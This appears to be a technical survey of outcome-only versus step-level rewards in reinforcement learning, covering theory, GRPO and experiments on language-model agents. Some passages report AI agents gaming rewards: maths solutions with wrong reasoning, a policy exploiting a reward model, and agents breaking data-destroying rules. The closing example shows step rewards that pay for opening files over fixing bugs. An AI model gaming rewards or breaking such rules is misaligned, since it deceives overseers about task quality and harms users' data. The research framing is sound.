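The concentrability of the best policy is 2 in this problem, because the record contains each right action in half of its episodes. The corresponding ratio for whole trajectories is 2ᴴ. When the score is a sum over steps, an agent can learn about each step from episodes that went wrong elsewhere. Under the all-success objective, an episode that goes wrong anywhere scores 0 and gives almost no information about its other steps.

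### Two coefficients for other kinds of outcome

Ren and Xie use two coefficients to identify problems that remain learnable. The first, κ (unrelated to the κ for logistic labels), measures how well outcomes distinguish candidate reward functions. For each pair of candidates, we add up the mean squared differences between their step rewards and divide the sum by the mean squared difference between the outcomes they predict. κ is the largest of these ratios.

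In the three-step example, left-right-right and right-left-left differ at all three steps, so the numerator is 3. They predict different outcomes for only two of the eight combinations, so the denominator is 1/4 and the ratio is 12. For H steps, the ratio is H × 2^(H−1), or about 10 million for 20 steps.

The second coefficient, χ, has the same numerator, but its denominator measures differences in the values the agent calculates when planning backwards. Under the all-success objective, the value of an action is its own chance of success times the chance that all later steps succeed. If later success is very unlikely, two actions with very different chances of success have almost the same value. χ is at most 1/v², where v is the smallest chance of later success that the planning uses. For sums, χ is 1.

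If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a generalised version of OPAC needs about (κH²C + χH⁴)/ε² episodes. This version requires a known rule that computes the outcome backwards from the last step. At each step, the result must be a smooth function of that step's reward and a linear function of the outcome from later steps. If the outcome is a sum of rewards, κ is infinite under its literal definition, because a total doesn't determine how much reward came from each step, but a separate argument gives the bound with κ = 1.

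The all-success objective isn't always hard. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 100 steps, and the right action always succeeds while the wrong one succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Even the worst policy completes 37 per cent of its episodes, so χ is at most about 7.5. In a record of randomly chosen actions, taking the right action at a given step raises the success rate by about 0.6 percentage points. Detecting this difference with a margin of four standard errors takes about 410,000 episodes. If the wrong action always failed instead, the record would contain an average of one success per 2¹⁰⁰ episodes.

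Other rules lose information in different ways. If an episode ends at its first negative reward, rewards of 1, 1 and −1 have the same total as ten rewards of 0.1. If the score is the largest reward in the episode and the last step always earns the maximum possible reward, every episode gets the same score, so more data cannot help.

### Exploration and visible progress

Ren and Xie prove their exponential bound for a fixed record in which the state contains only the step number. To check how much each condition matters, we can work out how many episodes the same problem takes with 20 steps and only one right combination.

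| | State shows only the step number | State also shows whether a mistake has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Record of random actions | About 1 million on average | About 524,000 on average |
| Agent chooses its own actions | About 524,000 on average | At most 20 failures |

Exploration alone saves only a factor of 2. The agent can avoid repeating combinations that failed, but each failure rules out only one combination.

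Visible progress alone doesn't help much either. A learner can quickly find the right actions for the first few steps from the record, but it can find the right action at step 20 only if some logged episode got the first 19 right. The state now shows the step and whether a mistake has been made, and a random policy rarely reaches the last step without one, so the concentrability of the best policy rises from 2 to 2²⁰. The problem is still exponentially hard, but now because of poor coverage.

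With both, the problem becomes easy, as it did for the combination lock with a visible path. Since there are only two actions, each failure determines the correct action for at least one more step.

A better logging policy can also make the problem easy, even if the agent can't explore and the state shows no progress. If the logging policy takes the right action 90 per cent of the time at each step, about 12 per cent of its 20-step episodes succeed, and a single success reveals the whole answer. The first success takes about 8 episodes on average instead of a million, although the concentrability of the best policy has only fallen from 2 to 1.1. With 100 steps, the same logging policy would need about 38,000 episodes.

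## What carries over to language-model agents

A language model that writes a proof, fixes a bug or books a flight fits the standard setting if the state is the whole text so far, including the task and everything the model has written or its tools have returned. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or a whole tool call. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) formulates training on checkable tasks this way, with a verifier, usually a program, that gives a reward at the end. Researchers call such training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

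Writing is deterministic, because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) note in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that writing without tools is therefore statistically equivalent to a one-step problem, in which the whole response is a single action. Tool results are less predictable, since a web page may change between visits and a test may fail only sometimes. The agent may also miss things that matter, such as the contents of a file it hasn't opened. For reasons like this, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says reasoning is often closer to a partially observable problem. Keeping the full history in the state restores the Markov property.

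If the state is all the text so far, the number of states grows like Aᴴ over H steps, where A is the number of possible tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token answers. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that bounds for tabular methods grow with the number of state-action pairs, so they are too large to be useful here, as they are for camera images. Two attempts that differ in their first token never reach the same state again, so the agent can't compare how they continue from a shared later state.

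### A final check is a late reward

A verifier that tests finished code gives a late reward, not a hidden sum of step rewards, because the last state contains the entire text. This is still true if it gives partial credit, such as the share of tests passed. Hiding the step rewards therefore doesn't make the task harder. The task is hard because there are so many possible texts and so few of them earn any reward. A single rating for a session of ten unrelated requests would be a hidden sum.

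Step labels on a proof therefore add new information about which unfinished proofs are still on the right track, rather than revealing rewards that were hidden in a total.

The table shows how the main assumptions of the earlier theorems apply to two kinds of agent.

| Assumption | Coding agent in a resettable sandbox | Agent on live websites |
|---|---|---|
| Few enough states to revisit | Fails | Fails |
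| Score is a sum of step rewards | Holds, with zeros before the last step | Holds, with zeros before the last step |
| Transitions stay the same between episodes | Holds | Often fails |
| Transitions are deterministic | Holds if the tools are repeatable | Fails |
| Log-odds of success are linear in known features | Poor fit | Unknown |
| Low coverability | Only for policies close to the base model | Only for policies close to the base model |
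| Function classes are realisable and complete | Unknown | Unknown |
| A fixed record covers a good policy | Only if the record contains successes | Only if the record contains successes |

The logistic model fits a repeatable verifier poorly because such a verifier always gives the same text the same label. A logistic curve can approximate this only at extreme scores, where it is almost flat and κ is huge.

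Coverability is more promising. Suppose no candidate policy is more than C times as likely as the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) to produce any given text. Then the base model's distribution covers all the candidates, and coverability is at most C. If the other assumptions of Chen and colleagues also held, their bound for outcome scores would be about CH³/ε² episodes times the logarithm of the class size. But their general algorithm has no efficient implementation, and developers train language models with policy gradients.

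### REINFORCE and GRPO

Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces the text y, and r(y) the score of that text. The average score is J = Σ π(y)r(y). The gradient of π(y) with respect to the model's weights is π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so

∇J = the average of r(y) × ∇log π(y).

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. Tool results drop out because their probabilities don't depend on the model's weights. One episode with T tokens therefore gives the REINFORCE estimate

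r × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where g_t is the gradient of the log-probability of token t. Every token gets the same score. If an attempt succeeds after the model corrects a mistake, the update reinforces the mistake as well as the correction.

Each g_t has an average of zero, because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1. Subtracting a constant baseline from r therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, and it can reduce the noise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gets its baseline from several attempts at the same task. In the form that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives for a tool-using model, every token in an attempt receives the weight

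(attempt's score − group's mean score) / (group's standard deviation + a small constant).

If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, each of its tokens gets a weight of about 3.9, and each token in the other 15 gets about −0.26. If half succeed, the weights are 1 and −1. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every weight is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update. *Cog-Rethinker* (2025) avoids training on such groups by keeping only samples with an accuracy between 0 and 1.

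Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to tasks that the model almost always fails or almost always passes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* subtracts the group mean without this division. In *InftyThink+* (2026), a model reasons over several rounds and summarises its progress between them, and all the rounds share one score. An early summary can therefore get credit for a later success whether the summary was good or bad.

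### Why long episodes give noisy gradients

Suppose an agent makes T choices per episode, each between two options, by flipping a coin, and only one choice affects the outcome. With a baseline of 1/2, the gradient estimate for the choice that matters is always 1/4 in the right direction. The estimate for every other choice is 1/4 or −1/4 at random. These errors are uncorrelated, so their squares add, and after n episodes the squared noise is (T − 1)/n times the squared signal. To bring the noise down to the size of the signal, the agent needs 49 episodes when there are 50 choices and 9,999 episodes when there are 10,000.

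The agent in this example succeeds half the time. When every step has to be right, the success rate falls as episodes get longer, and this effect matters more. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) analyses REINFORCE with a constant baseline, which GRPO approximates, and proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate (its squared mean divided by its variance) is of order n times the success rate, J.

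This is because almost all the information comes from the rare successes. The average gradient is proportional to J, and the variance of its estimate from n episodes is proportional to J/n, so the ratio of the squared average to the variance is proportional to J²/(J/n) = nJ. Each update therefore needs about 1/J episodes, a number that grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. The average gradient is also tiny at first, so even a noiseless update with a given step size would make little progress.

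### A task with 50 steps

Suppose an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. We can measure how much the agent could learn from a piece of feedback by the feedback's entropy, which for an event with probability p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a nearly certain outcome has almost none.

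| | 90% per step | 98% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an episode succeeds | 0.52% | 36% |
| Average attempts per success | 194 | 2.7 |
| Chance that a group of 16 contains a success | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Information in the outcome | 0.047 bit | 0.95 bit |
| Information in the position of the first mistake | 4.7 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Information in 50 independent step labels | 23 bits | 7.1 bits |

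At 90 per cent accuracy per step, about twelve in every thirteen groups contain no success and so produce no update. Even when a group contains a success, the update is crude because it lowers the probability of all 50 steps in a failed attempt equally, though about 45 of them were right.

The 23-bit figure is an upper limit because it assumes a grader can judge each step even after an earlier one has gone wrong. In many proofs and programs, a step that builds on a mistake has no clear label. A grader who marks only the first mistake provides 4.7 bits, which is still about 100 times as much as the outcome provides.

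Raising the agent's accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent per step makes success 71 times as likely, and nearly every group then produces an update. Fifty step labels then carry about 7 times as much information as the outcome, down from 500 times at 90 per cent accuracy. Step labels therefore help most when the agent rarely succeeds.

Real mistakes aren't independent. Motwani and colleagues tested a small model that solved 83 per cent of single school maths problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 39 per cent of chains of five problems, but it solved only 3.6 per cent. They attribute the gap to skills that only longer problems require, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

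Agents can also repair their mistakes. If the agent in the example fixed half of its errors, its effective accuracy would rise from 90 to 95 per cent per step. It would then complete 7.7 per cent of episodes, and 72 per cent of its groups would contain at least one success.

### What a pretrained model changes

An agent that picked at random from ten options at each of 50 steps would need about 10⁵⁰ attempts to succeed once. A pretrained model that is right 90 per cent of the time at each step would need about 194. Because the model already succeeds sometimes, it does not have to explore blindly. Researchers often measure its chance of success by pass@k, which *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) defines as the probability that a model solves a problem within k attempts. For the pretrained model in this example, pass@1 is 0.5 per cent and pass@128 is 48 per cent.

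Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the number of verifier calls needed for outcome-only training depends on this starting point. In their model, each prompt has one correct response of H tokens, with k options for each token. Some unknown weighting of fixed features always scores the correct token above the others by a margin γ. If the base model gives the correct response with probability at least α, a form of policy gradient can raise that probability to 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² verifier calls, ignoring logarithmic factors.

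Success rates differ between prompts, so the average result depends on the worst ones. Suppose the base model has at least a 1 per cent chance of success on 90 per cent of prompts and does no better than random guessing on the rest. Reducing the error rate to about 10 per cent takes roughly 100 calls, ignoring γ and logarithms, but getting clearly below 10 per cent can take kᴴ calls. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a matching lower bound for any algorithm that has only the base model and outcome rewards, so a better version of GRPO couldn't avoid this limit. But this is a worst case. Real tasks share skills, so practice on easy prompts may make success possible on harder ones.

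Better pretraining doesn't avoid the problem in their model either. If there are enough worked solutions to lift the hardest prompts above random guessing, there are also enough, up to logarithmic factors, for ordinary supervised training to reach the target error by itself.

Rewarding correct unfinished responses avoids the exponential worst case. If the verifier can check the text after every token, the task becomes a combination lock that shows whether each number is right as it is entered. With k options at each of H steps, the worst case falls from kᴴ calls to about Hk. For ten options and 50 steps, that is a drop from 10⁵⁰ calls to about 500.

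These results are compatible with the finding of Jia and colleagues that outcomes are almost as informative as step rewards, because that finding assumes a record that already covers good behaviour. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu point out that even a learner with an accurate reward function may have to query it exponentially many times to find a response with a high reward.

### Labels or computation

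Foster and colleagues count reward labels separately from the text the model has to generate. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of any response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base model. They study simple policies that adjust the base model using d known features, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from it.

An algorithm that explores deliberately needs only about d²/ε² labels, however large C is. But any algorithm must draw at least about C responses from the model, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the largest possible reward. The minimum stops growing at exp(R/β) because the penalty keeps the target policy from moving too far from the base model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000 responses.

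Poor coverage therefore increases computation, but not necessarily the number of labels. This helps if experts have to grade each proof by hand, but it helps less when an automatic test takes almost no compute and generating the text takes most of it. Foster and colleagues also show that, under stronger assumptions, exploring token by token can replace C with a ratio for single tokens, which can be far smaller.

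In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study why pretraining should produce good coverage. For a budget of N attempts, they measure how often a response drawn from the training distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution. They prove that this frequency determines how well a learner does when it draws about N responses and keeps the best.

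The usual measure of pretraining error, the average log-ratio between the two probabilities, is a poor guide to coverage. It can grow in proportion to the length of the response, and a bound based on it would require exponentially many attempts. If one response in a thousand never appears in the training sample and the model gives it a probability of zero, the average log-ratio is infinite, but the model fails to cover only 0.1 per cent of responses. The paper proves that next-token training can achieve good coverage without this dependence on length. Good coverage helps only if the training distribution contains good answers.

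Changing a model's starting point has the effect these theorems predict. In an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), models that had first learned to produce a target quotation quickly maximised a sparse reward for producing it, while an unmodified model never learned to.

### Which steps a success reinforces

A model can succeed often and still fail to learn a task if its successes reinforce the wrong steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies a model that already has the skills it needs and must learn which one to use at each step. For each skill and step, the paper defines the task-advantage ratio as the chance of passing the final check if the model uses that skill at that step, divided by the chance if it doesn't. On average, an update makes the model more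 likely to use the skill there if the ratio is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that if the ratio stays clearly above 1 for every right skill and below 1 for every wrong one throughout training, the model learns the right sequence in a number of updates that grows like H², up to logarithmic factors. This condition holds, for example, if each wrong step halves the chance of passing, however long the task is.

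However, the theorem's quadratic bound applies to the number of updates, not episodes. The algorithm keeps trying until it succeeds and learns only from the successful attempt, so the bound leaves out all the failed ones. If a model picks the right skill half the time on a 50-step task, and each wrong step halves its chance of passing, it succeeds about once in 1.8 million attempts.

The ratio can also favor the wrong digit. In another of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits without using the prompt. The verifier always accepts "1, 1", accepts "2, 2" only if the prompt was 1, and rejects everything else. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p for each digit. If its first digit is 1, it passes with probability p, and if its first digit is 2, it passes with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore 2p/(1 − p),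 which is above 1 only if p is above 1/3.

With very large batches, a model that starts with p above 1/3 learns to pass every time, while one that starts below 1/3 settles on "2, 2" and passes half the time. At p = 0.3, the model already passes about a third of its attempts, so it has plenty of rewards to learn from, but training on them moves it toward the worse answer.

### Starting with shorter problems

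If a model rarely succeeds on long problems, training can start with short ones. Motwani and colleagues analyse a curriculum that adds one step at a time and moves on only when the model is reliable enough at the current length. The number of episodes per update then grows in proportion to H instead of exponentially.

Suppose the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and the goal is to complete half of all episodes. Ignoring constants, starting at 50 steps takes about 194 episodes per update, compared with at most 72 for the curriculum. At 200 steps, the figures are 1.4 billion and 289. The analysis assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps. The curriculum also needs a checkable answer for every shorter problem, and those answers supply some of the information that step labels would give.

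*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a very small transformer that has to follow a path through a graph. It proves that with enough short paths in the training data, training with a policy gradient finds a step-by-step method that also works on longer paths, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Without enough short paths, learning becomes infeasible.

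### How much a count of bits explains

Several writers argue that outcome-only training is inherently inefficient because each episode provides so little information. Thinking Machines, an AI company, notes that a pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit, so training on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits. The company therefore expected, correctly, that adjusting a small add-on with 3 million parameters would work as well as adjusting the whole model.

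*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the run. It estimates that reinforcement learning from one score per episode provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models of 2025, and less than 1 bit per million tokens for long agent tasks.

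The essay *bits per sample* adds that most episodes provide far less than 1 bit, because the entropy of the outcome is close to zero when the model nearly always fails. A worked solution provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the model's chance of producing it. In the 50-step example, where the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, a worked solution provides 7.6 bits if it is the only correct one, while the outcome provides 0.047 bits on average. The essay concludes that outcome rewards are most useful once the model succeeds well over 1 per cent of the time.

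These counts are upper limits, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges, and the true amount can be far lower. Barzilai and colleagues give an example in which the model must find which of d input bits determine the answer, and any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time. The outcome has an entropy of about 1 bit, the most a pass-or-fail score can have. But for a model that starts with random choices, the task-advantage ratio of a right choice exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d−1), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for 50 input bits, so almost all of the entropy comes from luck. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information a learner receives from the information it can use.

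Some bits are also more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post its author calls speculative, argues that most of the information in pretraining has little to do with any particular task, whereas a success label is about exactly what the developer wants. It notes that reinforcement learning can produce large gains within ten updates. According to the post, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though it gives the model feedback on every token. The post also says, however, that one bit per episode is enough only when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour.

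Counting outcome bits also leaves out what the agent observes during the episode, such as an error message after a failed command. The model can use the message later in the same episode, but the policy gradient doesn't train it to predict tool results. REINFORCE and GRPO keep no record of wrong actions from one attempt to the next, and an agent needs such a record to solve the combination lock quickly.

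## Experiments on outcome-only and step-level training of language models

Researchers could compare outcome-only and step-level feedback directly by training the same language model on the same tasks with each, changing nothing else, and counting the episodes each version needs to reach a given score. Few experiments come close to this, because most also change something else, such as the number of labels or how the model samples its attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that evaluations of agents still focus on whether whole episodes succeed, so they provide little information about the steps in between.

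### Right answers from wrong steps in school maths

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares training signals and ways of ranking finished answers. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

In the outcome-only version, the model started from a prompt with five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers kept the solutions with the right final answer, trained the model on them, and repeated this for up to five rounds. In the step-level version, the model learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

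Two further versions began with imitation and then trained against a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions. One reward model learned from final answers and the other from human labels on individual steps. Every version wrote 96 solutions to each test problem and chose one by majority vote or by a reward model's scores.

| Training | Chooses by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
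|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome-only | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome-trained reward model | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step-trained reward model | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two versions got almost the same number of answers right, but the outcome-only model more often made a mistake in the steps leading to a right answer. Checking only the final answer means that such a solution gets the same reward as a flawless one. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

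The last column is noisy because human raters checked only 200 right answers per model and often disagreed. For the outcome-only model, the figure is 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough. For imitation, the corresponding figures are 4.8 and 18 per cent.

The first two rows compare the methods by how much human-labelled data they used, not by the number of episodes. Outcome-only training used between one and four tokens of human-written text per problem, while imitation used hundreds, but the outcome-only model had to generate up to 3.4 million solutions of its own. It also had a favourable start, because about 22 per cent of its attempts were right before any training, so 96 attempts at a problem produced about 21 successes on average. In theory, outcome-only training should work well under these conditions, where the reward comes late and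 the base model already covers good answers.

### Outcome labels can teach a model to judge steps

The two reward models allow a closer comparison of training on outcomes with training on step labels. People marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels for training one model. The other was trained on outcomes and learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer.

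Training a policy against the outcome-trained reward model gave almost the same results as training it against the step-trained one. When the policy had to write a single solution instead of choosing from 96, the one trained against the outcome-trained reward model did better, with 31.2 per cent wrong answers compared with 34.4 per cent. However, the labels were not the only difference between the two methods. The step-trained reward model started from the weights of the outcome-trained one, and the policy trained against it chose between candidates at every step instead of between whole solutions.

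Uesato and colleagues attribute the similar results to what the outcome-trained reward model had learned. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Recognising a bad step was apparently easier to learn than working out the answer. This resembles the finding of Jia and colleagues that the missing step rewards can be derived from a record of outcomes. Uesato and colleagues warn that their result may be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

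*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the same idea on agents. It trains models to judge episodes and rewards them only for the final verdict, then measures how often they locate the first wrong step. On a benchmark of agent episodes, this accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for three small models. The gains were smaller and less consistent than in maths. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and such episodes may contain no clearly wrong step.

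### Ranking finished answers to harder problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two reward models only on how well they ranked finished solutions, and used neither to train the model that wrote them. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K.

People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The step-trained reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, much like the all-success objective of Ren and Xie. The training labels stopped at the first mistake, so they gave the same information as an outcome label for a correct solution, and also gave the location of the mistake for an incorrect one.

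The step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems, choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from newer maths and science exams, with 100 solutions per question, it was right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3 per cent for majority voting.

The two reward models were trained on different data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the labels. The outcome-trained model was trained on roughly ten times as many solutions, while the human graders who labeled steps for the other model concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with their best reward model replacing the human graders. This let them label the same solutions in three ways: step by step, with one verdict on the whole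 solution, or by checking the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Judging the whole solution also worked better than checking only the final answer. The researchers attribute this difference to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, because a final-answer check counts them as correct.

The experiment tests how many samples a reward model needs when it learns from a fixed dataset. It shows that the reward model learns more from the same solutions when their steps have labels. It doesn't show how many fewer episodes a policy would need if it trained against that reward model, or whether the policy would learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

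### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for outcomes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with one reward for a right final answer and another for following a required format. DeepSeek used GRPO, with 16 attempts per question and 512 per update. Over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

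The company gives three reasons for not using step-level reward models:

1. It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale up.
3. A model will learn to exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process.

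Like Lightman and colleagues, DeepSeek found step-level reward models useful for ranking finished answers. But it judged that the models' benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation, and it published no figures for that comparison. R1-Zero therefore shows that outcome rewards can be enough, but not how many episodes step rewards would have saved.

Results depended on the starting model, as the theory of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu predicts. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not raise scores on AIME, while larger models improved a lot. Size wasn't the only factor, since an outcome-trained version of Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-trained version.

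DeepSeek published one comparison of GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm with finer credit assignment. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished response. The change in the critic's prediction after a token indicates how much that token helped. On MATH problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common setting that relies partly on these intermediate predictions. It came close to GRPO only when DeepSeek changed the setting so that each token's credit was the actual final score minus the critic's prediction.

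The company's explanation is that a model writing a long solution often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the result is hard to predict from an unfinished response. In terms of the theory, the critic's advantage estimates were too inaccurate to help.

### How many turns matter

An agent that works over many turns differs because most of its turns may have little effect on the result. For example, a coding agent has to choose the right file to change, but it may not matter which of two commands it uses to open the file.

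In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) ran a controlled comparison of GRPO-style training and training that gives each turn its own credit. Their agent, a small transformer, had to choose the correct door at a fixed number of points, with routine turns inserted between them in which every choice was equally good.

| Share of turns that matter | Updates needed with one score per episode, relative to turn-level credit |
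|---|---|
| All | 1.02 |
| 1 in 51 | 2.14 |

When every turn mattered, turn-level credit had no advantage, even though it made the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times as high at the start of training. When only one turn in 51 mattered, the ratio was 17 times as high, but this only halved the number of updates needed.

The routine turns add noise, as the irrelevant coin flips did in the earlier example. Pernot and Retault prove that if ρ is the share of turns that matter, perfect turn-level credit makes the gradient more precise by a factor of order 1/√ρ. If the credit contains random errors with variance σ², the factor drops to about 1/√(ρ + σ²). With one important turn in 51, ignoring constants, the factor is about 7 for perfect credit but only 2.9 if σ² is 0.1. Their analysis implies that a single score is inefficient because few turns matter, not because the episode is long. A long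 task in which every turn matters may therefore gain little from a critic.

The factor of 2 is a saving in updates, not in total computation. To estimate the credit for each turn, the researchers ran extra rollouts from every state the agent visited. One rollout from every turn of a 51-turn episode would add about 25 episodes' worth of turns, which far outweighs the saving. A critic network would avoid these rollouts but would make systematic errors, which the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers also did not measure ρ for any real language-model agent.

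*Turn-PPO* (2025) tests a critic on language-model agents and reports that training was more stable and efficient than with GRPO. Its critic treats each turn, rather than each token, as one action. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's result for maths, but the tasks differ. An agent receives the results of its actions after each turn, so its progress may be easier to predict than that of a half-written solution.

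Another method, GiGPO, needs no critic and, as *TRCA* (2026) points out, no additional rollouts. It finds states shared by several attempts at the same task and compares what happened after different actions there. This restores the main advantage of the tabular setting, but it requires a coarser definition of the state than the full text so far. For example, the state could be the web page currently open, though that may leave out important earlier events.

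### Learned step rewards for agents

A learned reward model can also score every turn. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trains such a model for agents that analyse data and uses the model's scores in reinforcement learning. The resulting agent did better than one trained only on outcomes. It answered 78.7 per cent of questions correctly on DABench and 64.8 per cent on TableBench, two benchmarks of data analysis.

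The outcome-only agent stopped improving after about 200 updates. By then its choices had become much less varied, with an entropy of about 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the agent trained with step rewards. Only the agent with step rewards became more likely to solve a problem within three attempts during training.

This looks more like a failure to explore than a noisy gradient, since more episodes might not have helped an agent that kept repeating the same approach. It resembles Barzilai and colleagues' example of a model that gets plenty of rewards but settles on a worse answer. Comparing the number of updates is an incomplete measure of the samples required, because it leaves out what is needed to build and run the reward model.

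*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds a score for each turn to the outcome reward. A reward model judges each turn several times after seeing what happened next, and the score is the average of those judgements. The paper cites an earlier system, RLAnything, in which combining outcome and step rewards consistently beat outcome-only training on coding tasks, text games and tasks that use graphical interfaces. In all these studies, the step scores come from a model that has learned from other data, so the agent receives information that its own outcomes don't contain. The studies are therefore a poor test of the theorems about hidden sums, which compare two ways of showing the agent the same rewards.

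Step scores can also be used to choose which attempts to continue. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to start new branches from promising points and abandon hopeless ones. Success rates rose by up to 5 percentage points on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and by up to 9.3 on FrozenLake, a small grid game. The benefit comes largely from better exploration, because the agent can restart from a good halfway point instead of having to reach it each time. The online algorithms in the earlier sections can't do this.

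### Checking actions against rules

Some intermediate actions are easy for a program to check. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) combined GRPO's usual outcome reward with a penalty for each action that broke a rule, such as a command that destroyed data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and repeated the experiment five times.

| | Outcome only | Outcome and penalties |
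|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Rule violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalties made the agent safer but not measurably more successful, since the difference in success rates was within the normal variation between runs. The experiment doesn't test how many episodes each kind of training needs, because the researchers chose rules that don't determine whether the agent completes its task. An agent rewarded only for the outcome wouldn't learn these rules from any number of episodes.

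In simpler tasks, agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke a rule in almost every episode. Adding penalties brought violations close to zero, although the full method also rewarded compliant actions and included a few demonstrations of good behaviour. Without these rewards and demonstrations, the results were unreliable. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalties, the agent's success rate fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid penalties is to do nothing.

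They also tried rewarding progress that a program could verify, and this did reduce the number of episodes needed. Even when every attempt in a group fails, some may get further than others, so GRPO can still learn from them. The method had no effect on tasks where no attempt made partial progress. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result on checking unfinished responses has a similar but milder limit, since the model must be able to find the next correct token by trial and error.

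### Step rewards that lead to the wrong behaviour

Adding step rewards can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose an agent gets 1 for fixing a bug and 0.2 for each relevant file it opens. It would earn 2 for opening ten files without fixing the bug, but only 1.4 for opening two files and fixing it.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding this: the actions with the highest total step reward, including rewards from later steps, must also lead to the best outcome. Scores that each look sensible can still fail this condition. If two actions tie, the agent may pick the worse one.

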